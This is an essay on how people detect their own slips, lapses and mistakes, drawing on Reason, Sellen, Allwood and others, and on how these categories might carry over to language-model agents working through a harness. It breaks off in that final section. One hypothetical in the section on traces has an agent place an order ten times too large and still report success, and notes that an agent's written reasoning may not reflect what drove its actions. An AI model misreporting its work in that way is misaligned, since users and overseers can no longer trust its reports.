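# How people catch their own errors, and which of those routes AI agents have

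## Kinds of error and the routes by which people catch them

Error detection, in the psychology of human error, is a person's realisation that something they did, planned or failed to do was wrong. For a long time researchers studied it less than the causes of error. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) describes a first phase of research that classified errors and produced aids for preventing them, after which researchers turned towards recovery as they came to accept that people will always make some errors. The psychologist James Reason, whose classification much of this literature borrows, argued for this change in *The detection of errors* (1990) because nobody can guarantee that errors will be eliminated, so people in high-risk work need better ways of limiting the consequences. Limiting the consequences of an error depends on somebody noticing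 it.

The same problem now comes up with AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal by repeatedly reasoning, acting through software tools and reading the results. An agent can take hundreds of steps unsupervised, and an unnoticed early error can spoil everything after it. Psychologists have grouped the ways people notice their own errors into a handful of routes, which we can look for in agents.

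### Slips, lapses and mistakes

*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) quotes Reason's definition of an error, which is that a planned sequence of mental or physical actions misses its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. The definition depends on what the person intended, and in a later chapter, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), Reason sorts errors by asking a sequence of questions about that intention. If the person did not intend to act at all, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If they intended to act but their actions did not go as planned, they made a slip or a lapse. If the actions went as planned but missed the goal, the plan itself was probably at fault, and the error is called a mistake.

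Blavier and colleagues illustrate the three kinds of error with the example of making coffee with a machine. A slip is an error of execution, in which the plan was right but the person did something they did not intend. They might pour milk into the machine instead of water, or make tea, because a highly practised routine interfered. A lapse is an error of memory, in which the person does not recall the intention in time, or at all. They might forget to make the coffee, or make it and forget that it is ready. A mistake is an error of planning, in which the person did what they intended but the plan was wrong. They might boil the water before putting it in the machine.

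A Flight Safety Foundation article on Reason's book *A Life in Error* retells one of his own slips. He was about to spoon tea into the pot while the cat clamoured for its dinner, and he spooned in cat food instead. Both tasks were habitual, he was probably thinking about neither, and the cat had drawn his remaining attention.

To tell a slip from a mistake, an observer needs some access to what the person intended, because the two can look the same. Suppose a host makes tea for a guest who asked for coffee. If the host meant to make coffee, the error is a slip, but if the host misheard the guest and set out to make tea, it is a mistake. Blavier and colleagues borrow two terms from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel to describe this: the phenotype is the error as an observer sees it, and the genotype is its cause. One phenotype can have several genotypes.

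Researchers draw the line between slips and lapses in different places. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defines a slip as an action that was not what the person intended, yet his list of slips includes skipping a step and forgetting the intention midway. Alexander treats lapses and omissions as the same thing, while Blavier and colleagues call omissions a type of slip. Planning errors are classified inconsistently too. Eldridge, Sellen and Bekerian (1992), in *Memory Problems at Work*, collected 182 memory problems, mostly from staff at two research institutions in Cambridge, and classified 44 of them as "action slips". The largest group of these, with 17 cases, was incomplete or inadequate planning. Under Reason's scheme, only some of the 17 would be mistakes; one case was a letter sealed without the enclosure it promised. Counts of "slips" from different studies may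 therefore measure different things.

### Skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based performance

Reason tied his three kinds of error to three levels of performance that Jens Rasmussen had worked out from research on operators in industrial plants. At the skill-based level, a practised person forms an intention and then acts smoothly and automatically, without conscious control. Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, adds that people cannot say how they do this. At the rule-based level, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule or procedure, which may come from experience, someone else's instructions or something like a recipe. People can generally report the rule. At the knowledge-based level, the person has no rule for the situation and has to state the goal explicitly, think up a plan and test it, either by trying it or by thinking through its likely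 effects. Rasmussen did not treat the levels as strictly separate, and the boundary between skill and rule in particular shifts with training and attention.

Slips and lapses belong to the skill-based level because they happen during routine activity. Mistakes are either rule-based or knowledge-based. In a rule-based mistake, the person misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one or fails to apply a good one. In a knowledge-based mistake, the person doesn't understand a novel situation well enough. Boiling the water first could be either kind. Someone used to a cafetière, where boiling the water first is correct, has applied a good rule to the wrong machine. Someone who has never made coffee, and reasons that a hot drink must need hot water, has made a knowledge-based mistake.

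Reason gives medical examples of the same four errors. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 on a prescription has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who adjusts an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney trouble but uses the wrong formula has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who does not adjust the dose because he does not know that such patients need it adjusted has made a knowledge-based mistake.

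People find it hard to leave the rule-based level when they should. Rasmussen quotes congressional testimony from the operators of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. One operator said he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which assumed a kind of accident the designers had foreseen. Another said the crew were still trying to work out which procedure to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening. They could have learned from the gauge that their understanding of the plant was wrong, but they relied on that understanding to interpret it. With mistakes in general, the faulty understanding that produced the plan also affects how people interpret the evidence against it.

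### Detection, identification and recovery

Blavier and colleagues, following Dieter Zapf and Reason, define detection as realising that an error has occurred, whether or not one knows what it is or how it came about. Zapf and Reason treat noticing and explaining the error as a single stage, followed by recovery. Abigail Sellen and Donald Norman add a separate step between detection and recovery, called identification, in which the person works out what the error was. Recovery means removing the effects of the error or, if they are irreversible, containing them.

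The three steps are easy to separate in the coffee case. The first sip tastes wrong, and the drinker knows something has happened (detection). They open the tank and find milk in it (identification). They throw the coffee away and rinse the machine (recovery). A different drinker might recover without identifying the error, by pouring the cup down the sink and buying one on the way to work.

Forgetting a plan can be a purer case of detection without identification. Reason describes the "I-should-be-doing-something" feeling, an uneasy sense that some action is due, which remains when a person has forgotten a plan almost completely. The person knows they have forgotten something but has no idea what to do, where or when, and can't repair the lapse until something reminds them. Reason treats this as one degree of forgetting, alongside the better-known experience of standing at an open refrigerator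 with a blank mind.

A person can also detect an error, identify exactly what is wrong, and still not correct it. Sellen and Norman (1992) open *The Psychology of Slips* with a person who meant to lock the door but leave the chain off. The person locked the door and then put the chain on, thinking throughout that this was not what they wanted to do.

People can also correct an error so early that the order of the steps no longer makes sense. In choice-reaction experiments, where people must press one of two buttons as fast as they can, researchers have recorded small contractions in the muscle for the wrong response, too weak to press the button, just before the correct response. Blavier and colleagues call these "error sketches", and report studies in which participants produced ten times as many of them as actual errors and corrected every one in time. It is doubtful that people detect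 error sketches, in the sense of becoming aware of them. The findings suggest that people recover from some errors in ways they could not report.

### Reason's three routes

Reason describes three ways people find their errors: they notice the error themselves, something in their surroundings reveals it, or another person points it out.

Johnson's lecture notes *GEMS* (named after Reason's generic error-modelling system) list examples of self-monitoring that range from correcting one's posture, through catching errors of speech and slips of action, to noticing an error in problem solving. At the lower end of this range, self-monitoring is automatic. Blavier and colleagues, who call the process auto-control, describe mechanisms that work like an immediate filter on the action under way, often before the error has fully developed. People catch many slips as they make them, and some just before,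 though too late to stop the first movement. Norman argued that a person who starts a slip and yet catches it must have a mechanism that monitors behaviour and is separate from the one that selects and executes the act. If a single process did both jobs, whatever corrupted the action would also corrupt the check on it.

Cues from the environment vary in strength. The weakest is ordinary feedback, information in the surroundings that suggests a mismatch to anyone who pays attention to it. The strongest is what Reason and others call a forcing function, which prevents the person from continuing until they have dealt with the error.

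The third route, other people, matters most when someone has misunderstood the situation. An operator who has settled on a wrong diagnosis under complex and stressful conditions tends to stick with it, and often only a newcomer can change their mind.

### Sellen's finer classification

Abigail Sellen divided the routes further in her 1990 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, San Diego, and in later articles. According to Alexander, she began sorting her cases by asking what kind of information the person used to detect the error and what they compared it with. The resulting classification has four modes, which Blavier and colleagues describe in detail.

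In *action-based detection* the person notices the error from how the action itself looks, sounds or feels. They may do so before the result appears or without looking at it. One kind of mismatch is between the action plan and the executed action, as when a typist knows without looking at the screen that a finger has hit the wrong key. The other kind is between the conscious intention and the executed action, as when a person who wants coffee finds themselves making tea. Every movement may be correct for making tea, so comparing the movements with their plan would reveal no error. Sellen explains that the person's attention went elsewhere and an automatic routine took over, so the action no longer matched the intention. The person can notice the error only when their attention returns to the original intention. An onlooker can seldom help, because nobody else knows that the person meant to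 make coffee.

In *outcome-based detection*, a person notices an error from its result, most often because the outcome differs from what they expected. Sellen lists four conditions for this: the person must have had some expectation, the effects must be perceptible, the person must be monitoring the surroundings well enough to perceive them, and they must connect the surprise with their own action. Any of these can fail. A novice may not know how the coffee ought to taste, and a host who serves it without drinking any won't taste the mistake. The last condition is the easiest to overlook. Alexander summarises a 1962 hospital study by Barker in which patients developed complications after medication errors. The complications were plainly visible but were mistaken for signs of the illness or reactions to the drug.

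A second kind of outcome-based detection works by a match rather than a mismatch. People check the result for a kind of error they know they tend to make. In January, for example, many people check the date they have written because they know they are likely to put last year's.

People can miss an error at the action-based stage for three reasons. The mismatch between action and plan may be too faint to notice. The intention may be wrong, as it is in mistakes, so the action matches it and people can't detect the error until they see the results. This partly explains why people catch mistakes less often than slips. Finally, the action may be correct but still have an unexpected result.

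A *limiting function* is a constraint in the surroundings that blocks further action until the person has dealt with the error. For example, someone who has taken the wrong key cannot open the door, even if they were not monitoring their actions and had no expectation about the key.

In *detection by another*, someone else notices the error. This is the remaining route when the person monitored the wrong aspect of the action and either couldn't see its effects or knew too little about the domain to judge them.

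| Reason's route | Sellen's mode | What the comparison is between | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | Action-based detection | The executed action and the plan for it, or the executed action and the conscious intention | A typist feels a wrong keystroke; a person finds they are making tea |
| Self-monitoring, using cues from the environment | Outcome-based detection | The result and the expected result, or the result and a familiar form of error | The coffee tastes of milk; a letter in January bears last year's date |
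| Cues from the environment | Limiting function | None needed: the action cannot continue | The wrong key will not open the door |
| Other people | Detection by another | What the other person sees and what they know or expect | A colleague points at the milk in the tank |

The two schemes match well except in the second row. Blavier and colleagues equate Reason's self-monitoring with feedback internal to the person, and his environmental route with external feedback and forcing functions together, which would make outcome-based detection environmental. Johnson, however, lists the detection of problem-solving errors under self-monitoring, and those errors usually show up in results. Each placement is partly right, because the information comes from outside but the person supplies the expectation and makes the comparison. Sellen's division is more useful here because it separates cases where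 the environment only contains evidence of the error from cases where it stops the person whether or not they look at that evidence.

Sellen's modes of error detection can be counted as three or four. Sellen (1994) names three broad categories in the abstract of *Detection of Everyday Errors* and leaves out detection by another person, probably because the article aims to describe how people realise their *own* errors.

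### What the diary study recorded

Sellen based the classification on a diary study. Alexander writes that Sellen asked seventy-five people to report every error they made during the day and how they had detected it. Sellen reports collecting nearly 600 everyday slips and mistakes, ranging from sensorimotor fumbles to memory lapses and errors of judgement.

Alexander reports that outcome-based detection accounted for 39.5 per cent of the errors, detection by another person for 15.6, action-based detection for 11.2 and limiting functions for 7.6. Lapses made up the remaining 26.2 per cent. These figures add up to almost exactly 100, so Sellen seems to have counted lapses separately and divided only the slips and mistakes among the four modes. Without the lapses, outcome-based detection accounts for a little over half of the errors, detection by another person for about a fifth, action-based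 detection for about 15 per cent and limiting functions for about 10.

She set the lapses aside because she judged that detecting them was a fundamentally different process. A person who has forgotten to do something has performed no action to monitor. They notice the lapse through a reminder, such as an object that happens to be associated with the intention, a lingering sense that a goal is unmet, a chain of thought or a deliberate mental review. The four modes therefore describe how people detect slips and mistakes, and applying them to forgotten intentions extends them beyond that scope.

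The most serious limit of the record is that it omits errors nobody noticed. The percentages show how people found the errors they caught, but not what fraction of all errors people catch, or whether they catch a larger share of slips than of mistakes. The number of unnoticed errors is unknown and could be large. In Barker's hospital study, a confederate of the researcher observed nine nurses and recorded 93 medication errors. By Alexander's account, the nurses noticed none of them, so none would have appeared in a diary they kept.

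Relying on people to record their errors also distorts the results. Eldridge and colleagues, drawing on their own diary study of memory at work, warn that people may forget some kinds of problem before recording them, so those kinds look rarer than they are, and that people are more likely to record problems with severe consequences. Both effects are relevant to Sellen's shares. A typist who corrects a wrong letter in a quarter of a second has no reason to record it, so the 11.2 per cent share for action-based detection is very likely too low, perhaps by a wide margin. An error that a colleague points out in a meeting is memorable, so people are probably more likely to record it.

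Diarists also differ widely in how much they record. In *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, 189 volunteers recorded an average of 6.4 slips in a week, with a standard deviation of 4.9. In the Cambridge study, a few people contributed many problems and others one or two, so a small number of industrious diarists can influence the makeup of a corpus of 600.

A person's account of how they noticed an error is also a recollection. For his theory of slips, Norman analysed only cases that the person or an observer had recorded immediately afterwards, and he tried to record what the person had been thinking and how they discovered the slip. Prompt recording reduces forgetting, but it helps less if people do not know what alerted them, which Rasmussen's remark about skilled performance makes quite likely at the skill-based level.

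The diary study is good evidence that all four modes occur in ordinary life, and fair evidence that people find many of their errors only from the results. It is weak evidence of how common each mode is relative to the others.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. By itself, the model only produces text and cannot open a file or send a message. Engineers make an agent by placing the model inside a program, called the *harness*, that can do these things.

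Suppose an office manager asks an agent to reorder coffee beans within a budget. The harness first assembles the *context*, which is everything the model can read at that step. It usually contains the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and a description of the available tools. Here the tools might be a search of the supplier's catalogue, a reader for the office's files and a function that places orders.

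The model generates text from this context. It often begins with reasoning, for instance that it should find out which beans the office bought last time. Then it writes a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as the file reader and the name of last month's invoice. The harness detects the call and checks that it is well formed, and perhaps that the agent has permission. The harness, rather than the model, then runs the tool and collects the result, called the *observation*. This could be the text of the invoice, or an error message if no such file exists. The harness adds the observation to the context and runs the model again on the longer text.

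The cycle repeats. The model may next search the catalogue, compare prices, place the order and read the confirmation. The cycle ends when the model writes a reply with no tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

Several features of this arrangement matter for errors. In the basic design, the model's parameters do not change during a run, so it can carry information from one step to the next only in the context or in a file it can reread. The context has a maximum length, and in long runs many harnesses drop or summarise the older parts, possibly including the line about the budget. The model normally does not erase tokens it has generated, though it can write a correction later. The observation holds only what the tool returns. If the ordering function returns only "order accepted", the quantity that went through is not in the context, and the model can learn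 it only by making another call.

Engineers can set up the harness to do more than pass messages. It can refuse certain calls, run a test after every change to a program, ask for human approval before any payment, or send the work to a second model for review. Any claim about what an agent "notices" therefore depends partly on whether the model produced the check unprompted or the harness had scheduled it.

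The *trace* is the complete record of a run's reasoning, tool calls and observations, in sequence. Researchers on agents use it somewhat as Sellen used the diary. The model generates the reasoning as text, which may not report what actually determined the next call, so the trace is weaker evidence of intention than its wording suggests. But the harness logs every call, whether or not anything seemed wrong at the time, so the order for forty kilograms instead of four is in the trace even if the agent finished the job and reported success.

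## Why people catch more slips than mistakes

A diary can't show what share of their slips and mistakes people catch, because it leaves out the errors nobody noticed. A few psychologists recorded those errors too, by giving people problems and having them think aloud while they worked.

In the experiments that counted both slips and mistakes, the advantage for catching slips ranged from large to none. In a table from his 1990 book *Human Error*, reproduced on the web page *Human Error* (2005), Reason describes the detection of skill-based errors as usually "fairly rapid and effective". He describes the detection of rule-based and knowledge-based errors as difficult, and often possible only through external intervention. Darby (2014), in *Error Messages*, quotes a later book in which Reason still calls mistakes "much harder to detect" than slips and lapses.

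### Thinking aloud over statistics problems

*Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982) reports what Blavier and colleagues describe as the first experiments devoted solely to how people detect errors. Ten people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems. Ten people, probably a second group, were told after each substep to check the previous one in various ways. The participants detected 25 of 56 errors (45 per cent).

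The most common clue was an extreme value, such as an average age of 340 (an invented example). People found some errors spontaneously, and others after feeling dissatisfied with some part of the solution other than the number. They also found errors by repeating a solution, but only when the experimenters had told them to check. The checking instructions led people to remove nine errors, though Allwood and Montgomery noticed that people tended to follow them in a routine or perfunctory way.

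About half of the detected errors were computational. To tell whether people catch computational errors more readily than others, we would also need to know how many of all 56 errors were computational.

*Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving* (Allwood, 1984) reports a larger set of results, from sixteen people who thought aloud while working on two statistics problems. Allwood sorted the moments when they evaluated their work into four kinds of episode. Suppose a student is averaging five exam marks between 58 and 74, and the correct answer is 66.

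- In an *affirmative evaluation*, the student judges the result against what they already know about the result to expect. They see 66 and accept it because it lies in the middle of the marks.
- In a *standard check*, the student looks over the work without suspecting anything in particular. They add the marks up again because they always do.
- In a *direct error hypothesis*, the student suddenly spots a real or suspected error and has an idea of what it is. They see 6.6 and realise at once that they have misplaced the decimal point.
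- In an *error suspicion*, the student finds the result or the procedure odd but cannot explain why. They see 6.6, think it looks low, and have to go looking for the reason.

An error suspicion is therefore detection without identification, while a direct error hypothesis combines the two.

Alexander reports that Allwood's participants detected 69 per cent of their errors. They caught 87 per cent of execution errors, which Alexander equates with slips, and 52 per cent of errors in the solution method, which she equates with rule-based mistakes. Most of the difference came from direct error hypotheses, which arise suddenly. Participants found 64 per cent of execution errors this way, but only 23 per cent of method errors. They found 22 per cent of execution errors and 26 per cent of method errors through suspicion, and 2 per cent of execution errors and 5 per cent of method errors through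 standard checks.

Suspicion led participants to 22 per cent of all execution errors and 26 per cent of all method errors, but after the sudden discoveries only 36 per cent of the execution errors were left to find, compared with 77 per cent of the method errors. So people seem to have caught slips more easily from the results as well, perhaps because a wrong digit often produces an absurd number, whereas a wrong method can produce a reasonable-looking one.

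Participants were worst at catching errors that were neither execution errors nor method errors. Execution errors made up 62 per cent of the total and method errors 21 per cent, and over half of the rest were skipped steps. If these are shares of all errors, not just the detected ones, participants caught only about a quarter of these remaining errors. Alexander likewise concludes from the study that people find their own omissions hard to detect.

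Allwood's episodes describe what people did when they found an error, which is not always what alerted them. Blavier and colleagues report this caution from Sellen. A direct error hypothesis can begin with a strange result or with the feel of the action, so the 64 per cent does not measure action-based detection.

### Searching a database

Rizzo, Bagnara and Visciola used Allwood's episodes in a 1987 study, which Alexander also summarises. Sixteen people thought aloud while finding and combining items in a computer database over four sessions. In one condition, task complexity varied between sessions, while in the other, participants looked for a different item each time in the same record. The participants detected 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, or 86 per cent, and got better at detection with practice.

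In the first condition, the type of error made almost no difference to whether people caught it. Participants missed 16 per cent of slips and lapses, 14 per cent of rule-based mistakes and 18 per cent of knowledge-based mistakes. In the second condition, they missed 5, 6 and 32 per cent. Knowledge-based mistakes now stood out, but participants still caught rule-based mistakes about as often as slips. (Alexander's percentages for slips in the second condition add up to only 96, so participants may have missed a few more than 5 per cent.)

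How participants found their errors differed much more consistently between slips and mistakes. In the first condition, they found 72 per cent of slips and lapses through direct error hypotheses, but only 15 per cent of knowledge-based mistakes. They found 57 per cent of the knowledge-based mistakes through suspicion. The second condition showed the same contrast, with sudden discovery of 82 per cent of slips and 29 per cent of knowledge-based mistakes. Participants could catch nearly as many mistakes as slips, but something usually had to puzzle them before they caught a mistake.

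The results for rule-based mistakes fell in between and varied by condition. Participants found 42 per cent of them suddenly in the first condition and 82 per cent in the second, the latter being the same as for slips. A person who has applied the wrong rule may still know the right one, and may recognise the error as soon as the database returns something unexpected.

### The pooled rates and the errors that survive

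*Human Error Types* (2024), an entry in SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety, gives average self-detection rates of 86 per cent for skill-based errors, 73 per cent for rule-based errors and 70 per cent for knowledge-based errors. The entry does not cite the studies behind these figures, but they may come from Reason's *Human Error*, which is on its reading list.

| Source | Slips and other skill-based errors detected | Rule-based mistakes detected | Knowledge-based mistakes detected |
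|---|---|---|---|
| Allwood | 87% | 52% | – |
| Rizzo and colleagues, first condition | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Rizzo and colleagues, second condition | 91–95% | 94% | 68% |
| SKYbrary, average and range | 86% (75–95%) | 73% (50–90%) | 70% (50–80%) |

The ranges fit the two laboratory studies fairly well. Allwood's 52 per cent would be near the bottom of the range for rule-based errors, and Rizzo's two figures would be near the top. If the averages came from these experiments, they add no independent support and are based on only a few dozen people working at desks.

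Even so, the rates help show how detection changes the mix of errors. SKYbrary puts 61 per cent of errors at the skill-based level, 27 per cent at the rule-based level and 11 per cent at the knowledge-based level. Suppose people make 100 errors in those proportions (the figures add up to 99 because of rounding). The last two columns of the table use SKYbrary's separate rates for errors that people both detect and correct, which are about 70, 50 and 25 per cent.

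| Type of error | Errors made | Share detected | Left unnoticed | Share detected and corrected | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 61 | 86% | 8.5 | 70% | 18.3 |
| Rule-based | 27 | 73% | 7.3 | 50% | 13.5 |
| Knowledge-based | 11 | 70% | 3.3 | 25% | 8.3 |
| All | 99 | | 19.1 | | 40.1 |
| Mistakes as a share of all | 38% | | 55% | | 54% |

People miss about 19 of every 100 errors they make. They miss about 28 per cent of mistakes but only 14 per cent of skill-based errors, so mistakes make up about 38 per cent of all errors but about 55 per cent of the missed ones. Someone who inspects finished work therefore sees a higher proportion of mistakes than its author made.

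The calculation depends heavily on how common each type of error is to begin with, which varies with the work. *Skills, rules and knowledge in aircraft maintenance*, which examines 99 errors reported by 72 aircraft mechanics, attributes high counts of skill-based errors largely to the number of opportunities for them. Most jobs involve far more routine actions than problem-solving, so people make many slips even though each routine action is unlikely to go wrong. If half of all errors in a job were mistakes, then at the same detection rates mistakes would make up two thirds of the unnoticed errors.

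Error types differ more in how often people correct them than in how often people detect them. People correct about four in five of the skill-based errors they notice, but little more than one in three of the knowledge-based ones. Slips are easier to correct because the person already has a correct plan and can carry it out, while someone who notices a knowledge-based mistake still lacks the understanding to make a better plan.

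Alexander cites a 1997 study by Wiegmann and Shappell of US Navy and Marine Corps aviation accidents, in which mistakes figured in about 58 per cent of major accidents and 55 per cent of minor ones. These figures are only loosely comparable to the calculated 55 per cent, and the resemblance is probably a coincidence. Whether an error leads to an accident also depends on how much damage it does and how quickly, and the study did not measure whether anyone had noticed the errors in time.

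### Control rooms and cockpits

In 1984 David Woods studied how crews handled simulated emergencies in nuclear power plants. According to Blavier and colleagues, he showed that operators easily detect their own execution errors but need an outsider with a "new mind" to identify a wrong diagnosis. Blavier and colleagues give no counts of crews or errors, so this result is hard to compare with the laboratory figures of 86 and 70 per cent. Still, a need for outside help with diagnoses implies a much larger gap than those figures do.

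The difference in setting could explain much of this. A statistics problem has a correct answer, can be worked through at the person's own pace, and often yields an absurd number when something has gone wrong. Alexander similarly criticizes laboratory research on error detection because most of the tasks were self-paced and fairly simple, with few competing demands. In a plant emergency, the readings keep changing while the crew is still interpreting earlier ones, and a reading that conflicts with the diagnosis may have several explanations other than a wrong diagnosis. Woods also studied a narrower class of mistakes, those in diagnosing the state of the plant, and all the crew's later plans depend on that diagnosis.

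Alexander's own study of aviation supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. She analysed 245 incident reports that flight crews on commercial passenger flights had submitted to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Most of the errors were lapses and mistakes, and in most of these cases an air traffic controller had to intervene. Relatively few were slips. Alexander infers that pilots catch and correct their slips before anything worth reporting happens.

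This is plausible, but incident reports are a poor way to establish it. Errors that pilots correct within seconds rarely lead to a report, and neither do errors that nobody notices. Reason himself writes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that many errors escape both the person who made them and their companions. Alexander's reports could contain few slips because pilots caught nearly all of them, or because many slips went unnoticed and did no harm. The laboratory experiments are better evidence because the researchers counted the errors that participants missed.

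### The argument from intention

The usual explanation for the difference starts with what people can compare their actions with. Alexander writes that to notice an error from feedback, a person needs information about the action or its outcome, a reference value to compare it with, and a way of monitoring the two. A person therefore notices an error this way only when the two don't match.

A person who makes a slip intended the right action but did something else. They still hold that intention or can easily recall it, so they can check what they did against it. They may notice the conflict during the action. If they don't, they can still notice it afterwards, because the outcome may also differ from what they wanted.

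A mistake matches what the person intended, so they can't catch it by noticing that their action differs from their intention. They usually have to wait for the result. According to Blavier and colleagues, Sellen concluded that internal feedback can reveal only slips, and that people discover mistakes through external feedback or a limiting function.

The result of a mistake may also look right. SKYbrary says people detect rule-based errors less often because the immediate response to the action is what they asked for. Suppose an air traffic controller clears a flight to 10,000 feet and the pilot hears 11,000. The pilot selects 11,000, the aircraft climbs, and the altimeter reads 11,000. Everything looks correct to the pilot, who is checking against the misheard number. The controller knows the intended altitude and can see the discrepancy, which is why Alexander expected controllers and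 other crew members to catch most mistakes of this kind.

Many problems also lack a clear standard for the result. Darby quotes Reason's point that the ideal plan is not always obvious. People can therefore overlook a mistake for a long time. A company, for example, may never find out that it chose the second-best supplier. Even after someone points out a mistake, people can go on arguing about whether it was one.

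People also tend to stop looking for errors once a result seems good enough. Alexander describes a 1981 study by Van Eekhout in which 36 marine engineering officers made 86 errors while dealing with faults in a simulated supertanker engine room. She takes it as support for the idea that operators overlook an error when their observations partly match their expectations. They finish the task based on the confirming evidence they have and do not look for contradictory evidence.

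If the argument is right, people should catch slips quickly and usually discover mistakes through a surprising result, which is roughly what Allwood and Rizzo's group recorded. But it does not follow that people miss many more mistakes than slips. If every mistake immediately produced something obviously odd, people could catch all of them from the results. In Rizzo's first condition, people came close to this, detecting 82 per cent of knowledge-based mistakes, most of them through suspicion.

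People can also discover their own mistakes before seeing a result, by comparing the plan with other things they know or with the intention behind it. A student who has chosen the wrong statistical test may remember, halfway through the calculation, that the test requires larger samples. The student then knows the plan was wrong, even though the calculation is going as intended and has not produced a result. Blavier and colleagues define a standard check as one that takes place independently of the results obtained. In Rizzo's first condition, such checks led participants to only a small share of either kind of error, and the share was no higher for slips and lapses (7 per cent) than for knowledge-based mistakes (10 per cent).

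### Slips that people miss

A slip conflicts with the person's intention by definition, but people sometimes don't notice the conflict, because the same inattention that let the slip happen can also keep them from seeing it. Rizzo's group gave a related explanation for the undetected slips in their experiment. People who were working something out at the knowledge-based level needed so much attention for the plan that they had less for the routine actions that carried it out.

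Woltz's *Errors in Skilled Performance* describes a method that he and Michael Gardner used in 1993 to count such errors. In the main task, people reduced a four-digit number to a single digit by applying simple rules to two digits at a time. For example, two identical digits became that digit, and two digits that differed by two became the number between them. During training, participants worked as fast as they could while keeping to 90 per cent accuracy, and the computer told them when they were wrong. Afterwards they aimed for 100 per cent, and could press the space bar to redo any trial they thought they had got wrong. Woltz and Gardner counted a wrong answer as an undetected error if the participant did not press the space bar. In a pilot study with 40 people, participants only occasionally said they had noticed an error and left it uncorrected.

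Woltz and Gardner expected skilled people to be especially prone to unnoticed errors. Practice turns separate steps into a single fast routine that a person can no longer inspect, and the routine may start on a problem that only partly fits it. Some of their results supported this. In a simplified version of the task, people who had practised certain sequences of rules made errors on 20 per cent of trials with unfamiliar sequences, compared with 10 per cent on new sequences at the start of training. Two further studies also suggested that memory for practised sequences can produce undetected errors. Repeating the same type of problem several times in a row did not have this effect. Distracting people by giving them something else to remember made undetected errors more likely in moderately skilled people but less likely in highly skilled ones.

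These experiments show that skilled people miss some errors in routine performance, so detection at the skill-based level may not always be rapid and effective. However, the experiments do not compare slips with mistakes.

Lapses are a larger exception, because a forgotten step leaves no action to monitor and often has no immediate result. SKYbrary notes that some lapses are hard to detect, even though its average detection rate for skill-based errors is high. The nurses in Barker's hospital study noticed none of the medication errors, 37 per cent of which were omitted doses. Skill-based errors include both slips and lapses, so an average across them probably understates how well people detect slips and overstates how well they detect lapses. The unnoticed skill-based errors in the calculation above may be mostly things people forgot to do.

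### Sorting errors after somebody has found them

The difference could also come partly from how people classify errors as slips or mistakes. They often classify an error only after it has come to light, when they also know how it came to light and what it led to. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), whose first author also ran the simulator study, argues that attributing an error to someone is a social and psychological process rather than an objective, technical one. It warns that knowing the outcome biases people's judgements about what led to it.

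If the way an error is discovered often affects how it is classified, slips could look easier to detect than mistakes even when they are not. Suppose a nurse draws up ten times the correct dose. If she sees the number on the syringe and stops, she will say she meant to draw up the smaller dose, and everyone will call the error a slip. If a colleague discovers the overdose at the end of the shift, an investigator will ask what the nurse believed at the time. She may no longer know and may suggest that she misread the protocol, so the same error could be classified as a mistake.

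This is a serious problem for diaries and incident reports, where the classification depends on what the person remembers. It is less serious in experiments where people think aloud, because the recording includes at least some of what the participant was trying to do before anyone found the error. A researcher can then compare the stated plan with the action. But people say little about actions they perform automatically, and researchers who hear a participant correct an error at once may be more inclined to classify it as a slip.

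Researchers can also disagree about how to classify an error when they know exactly what the person did. When one of Woltz and Gardner's participants applies a well-practised sequence of rules to a number it does not fit, the error could equally be a slip, in which a strong habit took over, or a rule-based mistake, in which the person misapplied a good rule. Alexander's comparison of Allwood's results with Reason's types depends on similar decisions. She treats errors in the solution method as rule-based mistakes, although a student might know the right method and lose track of it halfway through.

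### How large the difference is

Whether "far more often" is fair depends partly on whether one counts the errors people catch or the errors they miss. In the pooled rates, people catch skill-based errors only about 1.2 times as often as mistakes, but they miss mistakes twice as often as skill-based errors. The difference is larger in Allwood's figures, where participants caught execution errors about 1.7 times as often as method errors and missed method errors nearly four times as often. In Rizzo's first condition, there was hardly any difference by either measure.

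For people solving problems at a desk, then, "somewhat more often" is a better summary, and even that does not hold for every task. The stronger wording is justified when comparing how people notice slips and knowledge-based mistakes. People are far more likely to notice a slip suddenly, with an immediate idea of what went wrong, and Rizzo's group found this in the condition where overall detection was nearly equal. Woods's study may also justify the stronger wording for diagnoses during emergencies, but the summary gives no counts, so we cannot tell from it how large the difference was.

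The results suggest that how well people catch mistakes depends more on the task than how well they catch slips. Across Allwood's study and Rizzo's two conditions, people caught between 84 and 95 per cent of slips and between 52 and 94 per cent of rule-based mistakes. We would expect this from the argument from intention. People can notice a slip from the action even when the outcome is uninformative, but they usually depend on the outcome to notice a mistake, and some tasks give much clearer outcomes than others.

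## What counts as a slip or a mistake in an AI agent

People can notice a slip by comparing what they did with what they meant to do. We have to decide what an agent "meant" to do before we can ask whether agents also catch slips more often than mistakes. The intention could be the plan the model writes in its reasoning, the user's instruction, or some state inside the model as it generates the action.

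### Three candidates for an agent's intention

The written plan is the easiest to use. *PACT* (2026), a paper on training agents that operate graphical interfaces, defines a plan as the intended next interaction expressed in the agent's reasoning. It distinguishes a planning error from an "execution gap", in which the reasoning contains a valid plan but the action fails to carry it out. This closely matches the human distinction between a mistake and a slip. The harness also records the plan before the action, so hindsight can't distort it the way it can distort a diarist's memory.

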